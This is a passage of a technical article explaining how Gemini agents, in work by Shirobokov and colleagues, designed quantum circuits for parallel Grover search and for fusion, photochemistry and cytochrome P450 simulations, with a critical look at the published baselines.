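The arcsine proof covers one circuit for numbers of one fixed length. For the search problem, Shirobokov and colleagues asked the agents for algorithms that work on lists of any length, with a proved limit on the number of queries for every sufficiently long list. The agents' algorithms matched or beat the best published methods at every setting, with the largest savings in finding several items at once.

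### Grover's algorithm

Grover's algorithm (1996) finds marked items in an unsorted list by querying an oracle, which checks whether an item is marked but gives no information about where to look. With one marked item among N, an ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N.

The algorithm starts with all N positions in an equal superposition, then repeats two steps. First, a query to the oracle flips the sign of every marked item's weight. The second step replaces each weight w with 2a − w, where a is the average weight. In a list of four items, every weight starts at ½. If one item is marked, the query changes its weight to −½ and the average drops to ¼. The second step then turns −½ into 1 and the other three weights into 0, so a measurement is certain to find the item after one query.

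Longer lists need more repetitions. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996) showed in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* that each repetition rotates the state by a fixed angle towards the marked items. With k marked items in a list of N, the starting angle θ satisfies sin²θ = k/N, and each repetition adds 2θ. A measurement at angle φ finds a marked item with probability sin²φ. The state comes close to 90°, making success almost certain, after about (π/4)√(N/k) queries. Finding one marked item in a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) takes 804 queries.

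Further repetitions rotate the state past the marked items. If the list of a million contains four marked items instead of one, 804 queries have less than one chance in a million of finding any of them, because the state has turned twice as far as it should. Choosing the right number of queries therefore requires knowing k, the number of marked items.

### Fewer queries on average

The last queries of a full run barely raise the chance of success, because sin²φ is almost flat near 90°. Boyer and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early, measuring, and starting again if the measurement fails. In the list of a million, 596 queries succeed 84% of the time, and the expected total, including restarts, is about 706 queries. For long lists, the best stopping point reduces the average to 0.879 times the standard number of queries.

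A failed measurement in this method destroys all the progress. *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* (Fang and Heunen, 2026) keeps most of it by using weak measurements, which are less likely to reveal a marked item but disturb the state less when they fail. Suppose the state is at 60°. A suitable weak measurement finds a marked item half the time and otherwise moves the state back to 45°, so the next attempt needs only 15° of rotation. The expected rotation is 60° + 15° × (½ + ¼ + …) = 75°, compared with 90° for a full run.

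Even weaker measurements near 45° do better, because each query adds most to the probability of success there. If a failure sets the state back by a small angle δ, in radians, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 2δ. The search therefore needs about 1/(2δ) attempts, which together take half a radian of rotation, or about 29°. With the initial 45°, the total is about 74°, or 0.818 of a full run. Shirobokov and colleagues use the same query for the weak measurement and for the sign flip that the next rotation needs, so the measurement requires no extra queries.

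In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka (1999) proved that no quantum algorithm has a better chance than Grover's of finding a single item after a given number of queries. The lower averages don't contradict this, because some searches may take longer than a full run. Zalka's theorem implies that the chance of still searching when Grover's state would be at angle φ is at least cos²φ. Since cos²φ averages ½ over a full run, this rules out only averages below half the standard number, so it doesn't show that 0.818 is the best possible. Fang and Heunen prove that 0.818 is the limit for methods that keep returning to one angle, which leaves open whether a different kind of method could do better.

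### Several queries at once

A machine with m copies of the oracle can make m queries per round. For a single marked item, Zalka showed that this reduces the number of rounds by a factor of at most √m. Splitting the list into m blocks and searching them all at once achieves the full √m reduction. With 16 oracles, finding one item in a million takes about 201 rounds instead of 804, but the total number of queries rises to about 3,200.

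If there are several marked items and any one will do, the machine can run independent searches until one succeeds, as *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* (Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, 2000) proposed. Finding all of them is harder. *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries* (Grover and Radhakrishnan, 2004) divides the list into random blocks, which works best if k is no more than about √m. With 1,024 blocks, 32 items all land in different blocks about 61% of the time, but 64 items only about 13% of the time. The search state rotates about 1.4 times as fast in a block with two items as in a block with one, so no single number of queries suits every block.

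Progress on parallel search had slowed. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) combines full searches with partial ones, which find only the block that contains the item. The improvement over an established parallel method is "strict, though subleading", meaning it becomes negligible for very long lists.

In DeepMind's specification, all m queries act on one shared register, and the algorithm knows k. The two tasks are to find one marked item and to find all of them, and the answer must never be wrong. The measure is the expected number of rounds. The researchers set each task for 121 combinations of m and k, each a power of two from 1 to 1,024.

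For each combination, the agents had to prove that, for every sufficiently large N, the expected number of rounds is at most a certain multiple of a reference formula. The formula for finding one item is (π/4)√(N/(mk)). The formula for finding all items adds up the rounds for k marked items, then k − 1, and so on down to one. The researchers measured older methods against the same formulas, so the choice of reference doesn't affect the comparison.

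### Savings over the published methods

| Task | Ties | Improvements | Largest reduction in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item | 21 settings (m = 1 or k = 1) | 100 settings | 1.22-fold |
| Find all items | 11 settings (k = 1) | 110 settings | 2.57-fold |

The baseline for finding one item is harder to beat than the arcsine baseline. It includes Fang and Heunen's method, which was only two months old, and for k = 1 the researchers also combined that method with Zalka's blocks.

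They used a less strict baseline for finding all the items with one query per round. It repeats the early-stopping search for each item, which takes 0.879 of the standard number of queries. Using weak measurements in each of those searches would lower this to 0.818, a 1.07-fold saving that needs no new mechanism. Beating the baseline is therefore not much of an achievement in such settings, which account for ten of the 110 improvements.

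The largest reported saving rose from 1.4-fold in the paper's first abstract to 2.55-fold in a later one and 2.57-fold in the version of 17 November. The abstracts include no explanation. The last small increase probably reflects further searching, since the reported savings for fusion and photochemistry also rose slightly. The jump from 1.4 could mean that the agents had found a new mechanism, but it could also have come from a change in the task or the baseline.

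### Recombined ideas and new mechanisms

Shirobokov and colleagues divide the main techniques in the winning circuits into recombinations of published ideas and new mechanisms:

| Technique | Kind | Where it helps | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-loop pipelining | Recombination | Finding all, k similar to m or larger | Each register runs its own weakly measured search and restarts alone after finding an item |
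| Sibling sub-block re-search | Recombination | Finding all, k near √m | If an item is missing, the circuit searches again in blocks where it has already found one |
| Re-partitioned sweeps | Recombination | Finding all, k below m | Short searches use a new division of the list each time, and a weakly measured search finds the last item |
| Odd-parity joint reflection | New | Finding one | All m registers act as a single search |
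| Tensor-power conveyor | New | Finding all, k much larger than m | The circuit moves the weight of found items into storage registers without extra queries |
| Collective Johnson walk | New | Finding all, m at least 4 | The circuit searches over sets of candidates instead of single positions |
| Slice zoom | New | Finding all, k up to 8 | The circuit narrows the search to parts of the list, so later rounds have less to search |

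The odd-parity reflection probably explains the 1.22-fold saving. Each of the m registers holds a superposition over the whole list. The reflection flips the sign of every combination of m positions that includes an odd number of marked items. In a long list, the probability that a random combination includes a marked item is about mk/N, so the registers together behave like one Grover search with mk marked items. With weak measurements, the average should then be 0.818 of the reference.

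Independent searches don't combine their weights this way. If each stops at a small angle φ, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − e^(−mφ²). For large m, the best stopping point is where mφ² is about 1.26, which gives an average of 0.998 of the reference. Dividing 0.998 by 0.818 gives 1.22, the largest saving Shirobokov and colleagues report for this task.

### A walk over sets of candidates

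The Johnson walk produces the largest savings for finding all the items. It doesn't divide the list, so it avoids the problem of unequal blocks. The circuit prepares an equal superposition of every possible set of m positions, and each parallel query checks all the members of a set at once. Each marked member contributes a minus sign, so a set's weight changes sign if the set contains an odd number of marked members.

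Suppose the list has six items, A to F, of which B and E are marked, and m is 3. The query flips the sign of {A, B, C}, which contains one marked item, but leaves {A, C, D} and {B, C, E} unchanged because they contain zero and two marked items, respectively. The signs alone therefore can't distinguish the set that contains both marked items from one that contains neither.

The circuit makes that distinction by alternating the queries with steps of a quantum walk on a Johnson graph. Each point in this graph is a set of m positions, and two sets are neighbours if they differ by one member. For example, {A, B, C} and {B, C, E} are neighbours because swapping A for E turns the first into the second. Each step mixes the weights of different sets according to how many members they share, much as Grover's algorithm mixes the weights of single positions using their average. The steps are the same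 whichever items are marked, so all the information about the marked items comes from the signs.

Because the walk treats every position alike, all sets with the same number of marked items keep equal weights. So k + 1 weights are enough to describe the state, one for each number of marked items from 0 to k. The agents designed the steps to move the weight from sets with no marked items to sets with all k. This takes fewer than √(N/m) rounds. A standard search for one item takes about 0.79√(N/m) rounds, so a single pass for all k items takes less than 1.3 times as long.

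A final query records all the marked items in the set, and a measurement shows how many there are. If some are missing, the circuit keeps those it has found and searches for the rest, so it never gives an incomplete answer. A set needs at least k members to contain every marked item, so this form of the walk works only if k is no larger than m.

Shirobokov and colleagues list Zalka's work and earlier parallel quantum walks among the sources of the idea. They build the walk's steps with the quantum singular value transformation, a general technique for applying a chosen function to a matrix. The new part is how the circuit combines the parity signs with a walk that can collect all the items in one pass.

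### Why tests can't establish the result

A general simulator can handle roughly 40 qubits, which is far too few for even the smallest useful tests. With m = 1,024 and a list of 2,048 items, the query registers alone need 12,288 qubits. The kickmix simulator doesn't help either, because a search algorithm depends on interference between many positions.

Simulating small cases on a classical computer might reveal mistakes. For the Johnson walk, the simulation could handle much longer lists by tracking the k + 1 weights instead of the entire state, but someone would first have to prove that the circuit has the symmetry this shortcut requires. However many lists a test covered, the number of rounds could still grow faster than expected for longer ones, so the agents had to supply a proof.

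The theorem about rounds holds for all sufficiently long lists but gives no minimum length. It therefore doesn't guarantee a 2.57-fold saving, or any saving, for a list of a million items.

### Limits of the search model

The new circuits don't change the √N growth of Grover's algorithm. Known lower bounds rule that out, so for fixed m and k only the constant in front of √N can improve. A list a hundred times as long still takes about ten times as many rounds.

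The specification also does not count operations between queries, including T gates. This is reasonable if the oracle needs far more resources than the rest of the circuit, as it might when each query runs a long calculation. If the oracle is simple, the walk's operations could cancel out the saving. A fair comparison would need T-counts for both the new and older circuits.

The number of qubits is not counted either. For a list of a million items with m = k = 64, the Johnson walk needs 1,280 qubits for the positions, 64 for the query results and 1,280 to store the marked items it finds, for a total of 2,624 before any further helper qubits. These must all belong to one quantum computer, because the walk creates entanglement between the positions in a set. Searches in separate blocks can run on m smaller quantum computers with no quantum connection between them.

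Parallel search also saves time but increases total work. With 1,024 queries per round, finding a single item takes 32 times fewer rounds than searching with one query at a time, but 32 times more queries. If each query needs a fixed number of T gates, the T-count of the queries rises by the same factor. The machine also needs many more qubits. A search with one query at a time would be better by the spacetime measure that DeepMind uses for its other problems.

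In many practical searches, k is unknown. Fang and Heunen's version of their method for that case makes each measurement weaker as the number of failures grows. With one query at a time, it needs on average about 1.28 times as many queries as a standard search with k known.

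## Estimated savings for fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism

Shirobokov and colleagues report that the agents reduced the spacetime cost of the three scientific simulations, by 11.8-fold for fusion, 8.22-fold for photochemistry and 2.49-fold for cytochrome P450. The photochemistry figure probably overstates the agents' improvement, because the baseline's published numbers seem to be for a smaller simulation box than the new circuit's.

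### How the cost of a simulation adds up

A quantum simulation starts from the Hamiltonian, the operator that gives the energy of a system of particles and determines how the system changes over time. A quantum computer usually can't apply a Hamiltonian directly, because gates have to be reversible and a Hamiltonian generally isn't. The standard solution is to write it as a weighted sum of reversible operations,

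H = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + …

where all the weights are positive. The sum of the weights is called λ.

Suppose H = 3A + B, where A and B are gates, so that λ is 4. The circuit puts an ancilla into the state √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩, applies A if the ancilla is 0 and B if it is 1, and then reverses the ancilla's preparation. In the part of the state where the ancilla has returned to 0, the other qubits have undergone (3A + B)/4, which is H/λ. Adding a sign flip turns this sequence into a walk step, the block that the simulation repeats.

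Each walk step turns a state of energy E by an angle of arccos(E/λ), in one direction or the other. If λ is large, E/λ is small for every energy that matters, so two different energies turn the state by almost the same angle. The circuit then needs many steps before the difference shows. To simulate a time t with an error of at most ε, it needs about

λt + 1.04 · (λt)^(1/3) · (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3)

steps. In the fusion baseline, the first term is about ten million and the second is less than a thousand, so the number of steps is practically λt. To measure an energy to within ε, a circuit needs about πλ/(2ε) steps.

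The spacetime cost is then the number of walk steps times the T gates per step times the number of logical qubits. The agents could reduce any of the three. The fusion figures in the table are averages, because that problem needs runs of different lengths.

| Simulation | Circuit | Walk steps | T gates per step | Qubits | Total T gates | Spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Baseline | 9.60 million | 99,900 | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ |
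| Fusion | New | 0.75 million | 141,500 | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ |
| Photochemistry | Baseline | 8.93 million | 90,000 | 6,198 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| Photochemistry | New | 3.33 million | 30,200 | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cytochrome P450 | Baseline | 49,100 | 46,100 | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| Cytochrome P450 | New | 47,500 | 27,600 | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

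All three new circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they are better however one weighs the two resources, though the size of the saving depends on the weighting. The saving in T gates alone is about 9-fold for fusion, 8-fold for photochemistry and 1.7-fold for cytochrome P450.

### Stopping an alpha particle in fusion fuel

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it ignites. The fusion reactions produce fast alpha particles (helium nuclei), which heat the surrounding fuel as they slow down. Designers need to know the stopping power, the energy a particle loses per unit of distance. Experiments under these conditions are expensive and rare. *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most detailed classical calculations use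 at least hundreds of millions of processor hours a year and still only approximate the interactions between electrons.

Rubin and colleagues proposed simulating the electrons and the alpha particle on a quantum computer. Shirobokov and colleagues use a version with 218 electrons, one alpha particle and 216 fixed protons. The computer runs the simulation 50 times for each of ten durations, from 1 to 10 atomic units (an atomic unit of time is about 0.024 femtoseconds), and measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy after each run. The rate at which the average energy falls gives the stopping power.

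The baseline comes from the 2024 journal version of that study. Its figures give a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ Toffoli gates for all 500 runs. The 2023 preprint had estimated between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, so the estimate had dropped at least eightfold before any AI agent worked on the problem. The journal version also covers a different simulation method that needs 11.7 times as many Toffoli gates. Shirobokov and colleagues rightly used the method with fewer gates for their comparison.

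The baseline describes each electron by its momentum. In that description, two particles interact by exchanging momentum, and λ includes a weight for every possible exchange. These weights add 22.5 hartrees to λ for each pair of particles. The 47,088 electron–proton pairs and 23,653 electron–electron pairs together contribute 91% of λ's total of 1.74 million hartrees.

During each step, the new circuit switches to representing the electrons by their positions on a grid. This halves each pair's contribution to λ, but the switch adds computation to each step, which cancels the benefit. The net saving comes from operations that the position representation makes possible. The Pauli exclusion principle prevents two electrons with the same spin from being in the same place. Since an electron has only two possible spins, a grid point can hold at most two.

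The energy of a proton's attraction to the electrons at one grid point is proportional to their number, n. A straightforward weighted sum has a separate term for each electron that might be there, so λ includes the same potential 218 times. The new circuit instead checks all the electrons against the grid point and multiplies the phase by i for each one it finds there. In a second branch of the superposition, it multiplies by −i. The average of the two branches is cos(πn/2):

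| Electrons on the point | First branch | Second branch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | i | −i | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average equals 1 − n, which is the right interaction apart from a sign and a constant that has no measurable effect. The average never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so λ needs to include the potential at that point only once. With three electrons on the point, the average would be 0 instead of −2, and the circuit would be wrong. The Lean proof shows that three electrons can't occupy the same point in states with the proper exchange symmetry, which are the only states the specification covers.

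Checking every electron takes many T gates, so it is worthwhile only where the potential is strong. The circuit therefore does this only for the part of the potential above 1.4 hartrees, which is significant only within about 0.6 bohr of a particle (a bohr is about half an ångström). It adds up the weak remainder pair by pair, at 0.74 hartrees each. Together, these changes reduce λ from 1.74 million to 135,600 hartrees.

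A smaller saving comes from how the circuit handles the protons, which don't sit exactly on grid points. For each proton, the circuit shifts all the electrons so that the proton lines up with the grid, then shifts them back. The shift depends on the total momentum of the 218 electrons. Earlier versions of the circuit added up all the momenta four times per walk step, which used about a fifth of the T gates. The final version keeps the total in 42 qubits between steps, which halves the number of additions and cuts the T gates per step by 10%.

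Overall, the new circuit needs 12.8 times fewer walk steps and 1.30 times fewer qubits, but 1.42 times as many T gates per step. Multiplying and dividing these rounded figures gives

12.8 × 1.30 ÷ 1.42 = 11.7

and the unrounded figures give the reported 11.8. Almost the entire saving therefore depends on the lower λ. The reduction in qubits comes from the ancillas, which fell from 1,702 to 390, while the other 3,948 qubits store the particles and are fixed by the specification.

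### A molecule that reacts to light

Most calculations in chemistry use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which treats nuclei as stationary when calculating the electrons' behaviour because nuclei are thousands of times heavier. The approximation can fail when light excites a molecule, because electrons and nuclei may then move on similar timescales. Without it, exact simulations on classical computers become exponentially harder as the number of particles grows.

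A quantum computer can treat nuclei and electrons in the same way. In *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics*, Kassal (2008) found that for reactions with more than about four atoms, this would be more efficient than using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation on a quantum computer.

The baseline is much more recent. In *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026), Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, most of whom work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, estimated the resources needed to simulate five reactions. The largest involves C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, a molecule similar to some that chemists have proposed for harvesting solar energy. When light strikes it, protons and electrons move together. Simulating one femtosecond of this reaction would take an estimated 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates and 6,198 qubits.

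Three changes to the walk step account for nearly all of the reduction in T gates per step:

| Part of a walk step | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or copying coordinates | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Calculating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |

The molecule has 234 particles, so it has 27,261 pairs that attract or repel each other. Pocrnic and colleagues use a single interaction circuit, attached to two fixed groups of qubits, instead of building a separate circuit for each pair. In each branch of the superposition, the computer swaps the coordinates of one pair into these groups, applies the interaction and swaps them back. The number of T gates then grows with the number of particles instead of the number of pairs.

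The agents' circuit copies the coordinates instead, which works because the interaction depends only on the positions and doesn't change them. Copying needs about as many T gates as one of the two swaps, and erasing the copies by measurement takes only 908 more T gates.

The second change is to how the circuit computes the electrical energy of a pair of particles, which is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The circuit can easily calculate r² from the coordinates, but obtaining 1/r from r² would normally take a square root and a division. Pocrnic and colleagues avoid both. They prepare an equal superposition of the numbers m from 0 to M − 1 and give a branch the sign +1 if m²r² is less than M². The remaining branches alternate between +1 and −1, so they cancel. If M is 16 and r is 4, the four branches from 0 to 3 have the sign +1 and the other twelve cancel, which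 leaves an average of 4/16, or 1/4, which equals 1/r. Multiplying m² by r² takes the most computation.

The new circuit divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each one by a cubic polynomial, written in the form

(1 − x)³w₀ + 3x(1 − x)²w₁ + 3x²(1 − x)w₂ + x³w₃

Here x is the position within the interval, from 0 to 1, and the w's are numbers from a table. The factors in front of them are the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 of three random numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than x. The circuit compares x with three registers that each hold an equal superposition of all possible values, counts how many are smaller, and looks up the matching w, so it never has to calculate a power of x. The average over the branches is the polynomial. Statisticians already knew this way of sampling from a polynomial, and Shirobokov and colleagues cite their work.

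The third change uses the fact that a nucleus with charge 6 attracts an electron exactly as six unit charges in the same place would. The baseline prepares a superposition with unequal weights for the nuclei. The new circuit prepares an equal superposition and uses simple logic to assign each nucleus as many branches as its charge, so each carbon nucleus gets six and each hydrogen nucleus gets one. This idea had appeared in earlier quantum algorithms, but the agents applied it to every weight in the sum.

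### A possible mismatch in the size of the box

The changes to the walk step account for only part of the photochemistry saving. They reduce the T gates per step by a factor of 2.98, and the number of qubits falls by a factor of 1.03. The remaining factor of 2.68 comes from the drop in λ from 216,000 to 80,450 hartrees.

Most of that reduction may have nothing to do with the circuit. The simulation places the particles in a box with a fixed number of grid points. A wider box puts the points further apart, so the strongest interaction that the grid can represent is weaker and λ is smaller. Shirobokov and colleagues specify a box 44 ångströms wide, which is 83 bohr. But the formula for λ in the study by Pocrnic and colleagues matches their published value only if the box is 44 bohr wide:

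| Width of the box | Interactions | Motion | Total λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 bohr | 169,100 | 46,900 | 216,000 |
| 44 ångströms (83.15 bohr) | 89,500 | 13,100 | 102,600 |

The agreement to three figures is unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody seems to have calculated the baseline with a width of 44 bohr and labelled it in ångströms. If so, the baseline for the box in the specification would need fewer walk steps by a factor of 2.1, and the saving would fall from 8.22-fold to about 3.9-fold. The agents' circuit would still account for the last part of the reduction in λ, from 102,600 to 80,450.

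Shirobokov and colleagues mention the 44-ångström width when they explain the new λ but keep the published λ for the baseline. This doesn't affect the Lean proof, because the proof concerns only the new circuit.

### An enzyme that breaks down medicines

Cytochrome P450 reacts through a short-lived form called Compound I, whose behaviour depends on several states with different electron spins and very similar energies. The usual approximate methods give different orders for these energies, so researchers often use Compound I as a test case for quantum phase estimation. This algorithm finds the energy of a quantum state by applying walk steps and measuring how much the state's phase changes.

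The model has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals (regions that an electron can occupy) and needs only 116 qubits to store them. The baseline already shifts the energy scale so that the energies of interest lie near one end of the range, where a small difference in energy changes the angle of a walk step much more than in the middle. The weights add up to a λ of about 97 hartrees, but the baseline takes only as many steps as one would expect for a λ of 31.

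Each term of the Hamiltonian acts on its own combination of orbitals. Before applying a term, the walk step performs 57 rotations that turn this combination into a single orbital, and afterwards reverses them. Each of the several hundred combinations has its own 57 angles. The baseline stores the index of the chosen combination in binary and uses it to look up the angles in a table, 19 at a time. These 19 angles occupy 247 qubits, more than half of the total.

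The agents' circuit uses a one-hot register, which has one qubit for each possible choice and sets only the chosen one to 1. If there are four choices and a certain bit of an angle should be 1 for choices 2 and 4, the circuit can compute that bit as the XOR of the second and fourth qubits, which takes only CNOT gates. If the register held a binary number instead, the circuit would first need Toffoli or similar gates to recognise which choice it represents. Because the circuit no longer needs a table lookup for the angles, it can produce each bit when a rotation needs it and do without the 247-qubit register.

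A simple one-hot register would need hundreds of qubits. Caesura and colleagues (2025) tried this and found it slightly worse than binary for that reason, and they suggested mixing the two encodings. The agents did so by having each of the 145 qubits in their register stand for two combinations, with one more qubit to record which of the two is meant. Building the register takes only 296 T gates. The circuit uses the same idea to look up the weights of the terms. Together, the two uses account for 96% of the T gates saved per step.

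A smaller saving comes from the swaps between qubits. The baseline performs its rotations only on the qubits for spin-up electrons, so it has to swap the 58 spin-down qubits into their place and back. Swapping two qubits flips the sign of one Bell state, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, and leaves the other three unchanged. The new circuit checks whether an odd number of the 58 pairs are in that state and, if so, flips the sign once. Two consecutive swaps can share this check, which halves the number of T gates they need.

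The final circuit reduces T gates per step by a factor of 1.67, qubits by a factor of 1.44 and the number of steps by 3%. Most of the 3% comes from a better estimate of the lowest energy, calculated classically and checked with Lean, rather than from a change to the circuit.

### Two strengthened baselines

The savings for photochemistry and cytochrome P450 would have looked larger if Shirobokov and colleagues had used the published baselines unchanged. For photochemistry, the published estimate assumes 12.1 million walk steps. Two of its authors later proved that the same method needs about 1.36 times fewer steps. Shirobokov and colleagues applied this result to the baseline, although the later paper hadn't covered this molecule.

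For cytochrome P450, they also fixed an inconsistency in the published estimate, which had combined energies from two slightly different Hamiltonians. They shortened the angles from 15 to 13 bits and added recent methods for reusing qubits. The number of qubits dropped from 1,150 to 481, while the number of Toffoli gates per step rose from 9,535 to 11,517.

| Simulation | Published spacetime cost | Strengthened baseline | Saving over the published cost | Reported saving |
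|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photochemistry | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 11-fold | 8.22-fold |
| Cytochrome P450 | 2.26 × 10¹² | 1.09 × 10¹² | 5-fold | 2.49-fold |

This makes the 2.49-fold saving the most convincing of the three. The agents had to beat a design to which experts had just added their best recent ideas, which alone had roughly halved the resources it needed. The photochemistry baseline was only months old, but the possible error in the box outweighs the correction Shirobokov and colleagues made.

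They used the fusion baseline as published in 2024. The correction for photochemistry wouldn't have changed it, because the baseline's formula for the number of steps already starts with λt, not 1.36 λt. However, specialists might have been able to improve the older circuit in other ways, as they did for cytochrome P450. The size of any such improvement is hard to estimate, but it would have to be large to explain much of an 11.8-fold saving.

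### Rotations that nobody has computed

A walk step turns each state by arccos(E/λ), but simulating time evolution requires a turn proportional to E. The circuit therefore alternates walk steps with rotations of a single ancilla, whose angles are chosen so that the sequence applies a polynomial approximating the desired evolution. The photochemistry circuit needs 3,326,848 of these rotations.

The Lean solution proves that suitable angles exist and that short sequences of Clifford and T gates can approximate the rotations well enough. It includes the sequences' T gates and errors in the totals, but it doesn't list the angles or the sequences. A known algorithm can compute the angles in time that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, but nobody has run it for a sequence this long.

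The circuit therefore could not yet run on a quantum computer, even one that was large enough. The comparison with the baseline is fair in this respect, because the baseline's angles have not been computed either, and its longer sequence would make them harder to compute. Computing a few million angles also seems a modest obstacle compared with building the machine.

### Starting states and repeated runs

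None of the three estimates includes preparing the starting state. Rubin and colleagues calculated that this would add a negligible amount to the fusion simulation, but only because they accepted an approximate starting state. Researchers believe that preparing the exact thermal state of many interacting electrons is exponentially hard in general, even for a quantum computer. The proposal therefore draws the starting states from a standard approximation. The Lean proof guarantees that the simulated evolution has an error of at most 0.01, but doesn't cover errors in the starting state.

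Shirobokov and colleagues argue that for photochemistry, too, the evolution needs far more resources than the preparation. Their estimate covers only one femtosecond, though, and many chemical processes last much longer. The number of T gates grows in proportion to the simulated time, so 100 femtoseconds would take about 10¹³. By contrast, Pocrnic and colleagues found that reducing the error by a factor of a billion would increase their Toffoli count by only about half.

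For cytochrome P450, the number of runs needed depends on the starting state. Phase estimation on an approximate state gives the lowest energy with a probability equal to the squared overlap between that state and the true lowest-energy state. If the probability is 25%, it takes four runs on average to get the lowest energy once, and each run needs a newly prepared state.

### An enzyme model that classical computers can solve

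Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that a classical method called DMRG, running on graphics processors, can now solve the 58-orbital model of Compound I, so the model no longer requires a quantum computer. But the solution doesn't settle the scientific question, because the two lowest spin states differ by less than a thousandth of a hartree and the orbitals omitted from the model affect the energies by more than that.

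The new quantum circuit wouldn't settle the question either. It leaves out the same orbitals, and its allowed error of a thousandth of a hartree is larger than the energy difference between the two states. Reducing the error tenfold would take about ten times as many walk steps. The circuit could still separate these states from a third, which is about 75 thousandths of a hartree higher.

Shirobokov and colleagues kept the model because other studies use it as a benchmark, and they expect the improvements to carry over to larger models. This is reasonable, since the one-hot method doesn't require exactly 58 orbitals. But the trade-off between one-hot and binary encoding depends on the number of terms, so the saving for a larger model may not be 2.49-fold.

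The specification also fixes how the Hamiltonian is divided into terms, so the agents weren't allowed to look for a better division. Better divisions have produced much of the recent progress on this problem.

### Hardware that could run the circuits

Shirobokov and colleagues define two classes of future machine to judge how far away these simulations are. The table gives their ranges for the largest circuit each class could run, and also includes the much smaller "megaquop" machine that Preskill expects first.

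| Machine | Logical qubits | T gates or operations |
|---|---|---|
| Megaquop | About 100 | About 10⁶ |
| Medium-term | 500 to 2,000 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ |
| Application-scale | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ |

The cytochrome P450 circuit, with 333 qubits and 1.31 × 10⁹ T gates, is within reach of the better medium-term machines. The strengthened baseline and the published estimate were too, so the agents' work widens the margin but does not move the problem into an easier class.

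The improvement matters more for the other two simulations because their baselines needed more T gates than even the best application-scale machine could provide, while the new circuits are well within its limits. If the photochemistry baseline used the wrong box, the corrected baseline would need about 3.8 × 10¹¹ T gates, which is still too many, but only slightly.

The agents could not have made either circuit fit on a medium-term machine, because the specifications require 3,948 qubits just to store the particles for fusion and 5,616 for photochemistry, and such a machine has at most 2,000. These qubits make up more than 90% of the qubits in each new circuit. Reducing their number would require a different description of the physics. Pocrnic and colleagues suggest pseudopotentials, which replace a nucleus and its innermost electrons with a single simplified object. This would leave fewer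 electrons to simulate and allow a coarser grid.

These circuits are still far too large for the first error-corrected machines. The cytochrome P450 circuit has over a thousand times as many T gates as a megaquop machine could run, and the other two have about a hundred thousand times as many. Shirobokov and colleagues write that the circuits must improve by several more orders of magnitude to run on early hardware.

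If a machine could perform a million T gates per second, one after another, the cytochrome P450 circuit would take about 22 minutes, and one femtosecond of photochemistry would take 28 hours. An average fusion run would take 29 hours, and all 500 runs would take about 20 months. The fusion runs are independent, so several machines could share them.

### Assessments from outside Google

Shirobokov and colleagues announced these results less than two weeks ago, and quantum-computing researchers outside Google do not seem to have published an assessment yet. The news coverage mostly repeats the company's own figures, though 凤凰网 also reports Google's caution that the savings are reductions in the resources the algorithms need, not measurements on a quantum computer.

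The baselines have not been run through a proof checker, and they need review by outside specialists more than the new circuits do. The most urgent question is how wide the photochemistry box is, which Pocrnic and colleagues could probably answer by looking up the value they used.

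## Comparing the two systems on cost, size and generality

AlphaTensor-Quantum's T-counts aren't directly comparable with the Gemini agents' spacetime costs. Ruiz and colleagues count only T gates and, with gadgets, count a Toffoli gate as two T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues multiply the number of T gates by the number of qubits, and count a Toffoli gate as four T gates. The different Toffoli values alone are enough to reverse the order of the agents' two best arcsine circuits.

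### Repricing the Toffoli gate

The agents' final arcsine circuit has 776 Toffoli-type gates (the four-T ANDs) and 594 individual T gates. Their best classically testable circuit has 1,038 Toffoli gates and no individual T gates. Both use 100 qubits, so the one with fewer T gates also has the lower spacetime cost. Shirobokov and colleagues compare them only at four T gates per Toffoli gate, but their gate counts are enough to work out the comparison at two:

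| T gates per Toffoli gate | Testable circuit | Final circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,038 × 4 = 4,152 | 776 × 4 + 594 = 3,698 |
| 2 | 1,038 × 2 = 2,076 | 776 × 2 + 594 = 2,146 |

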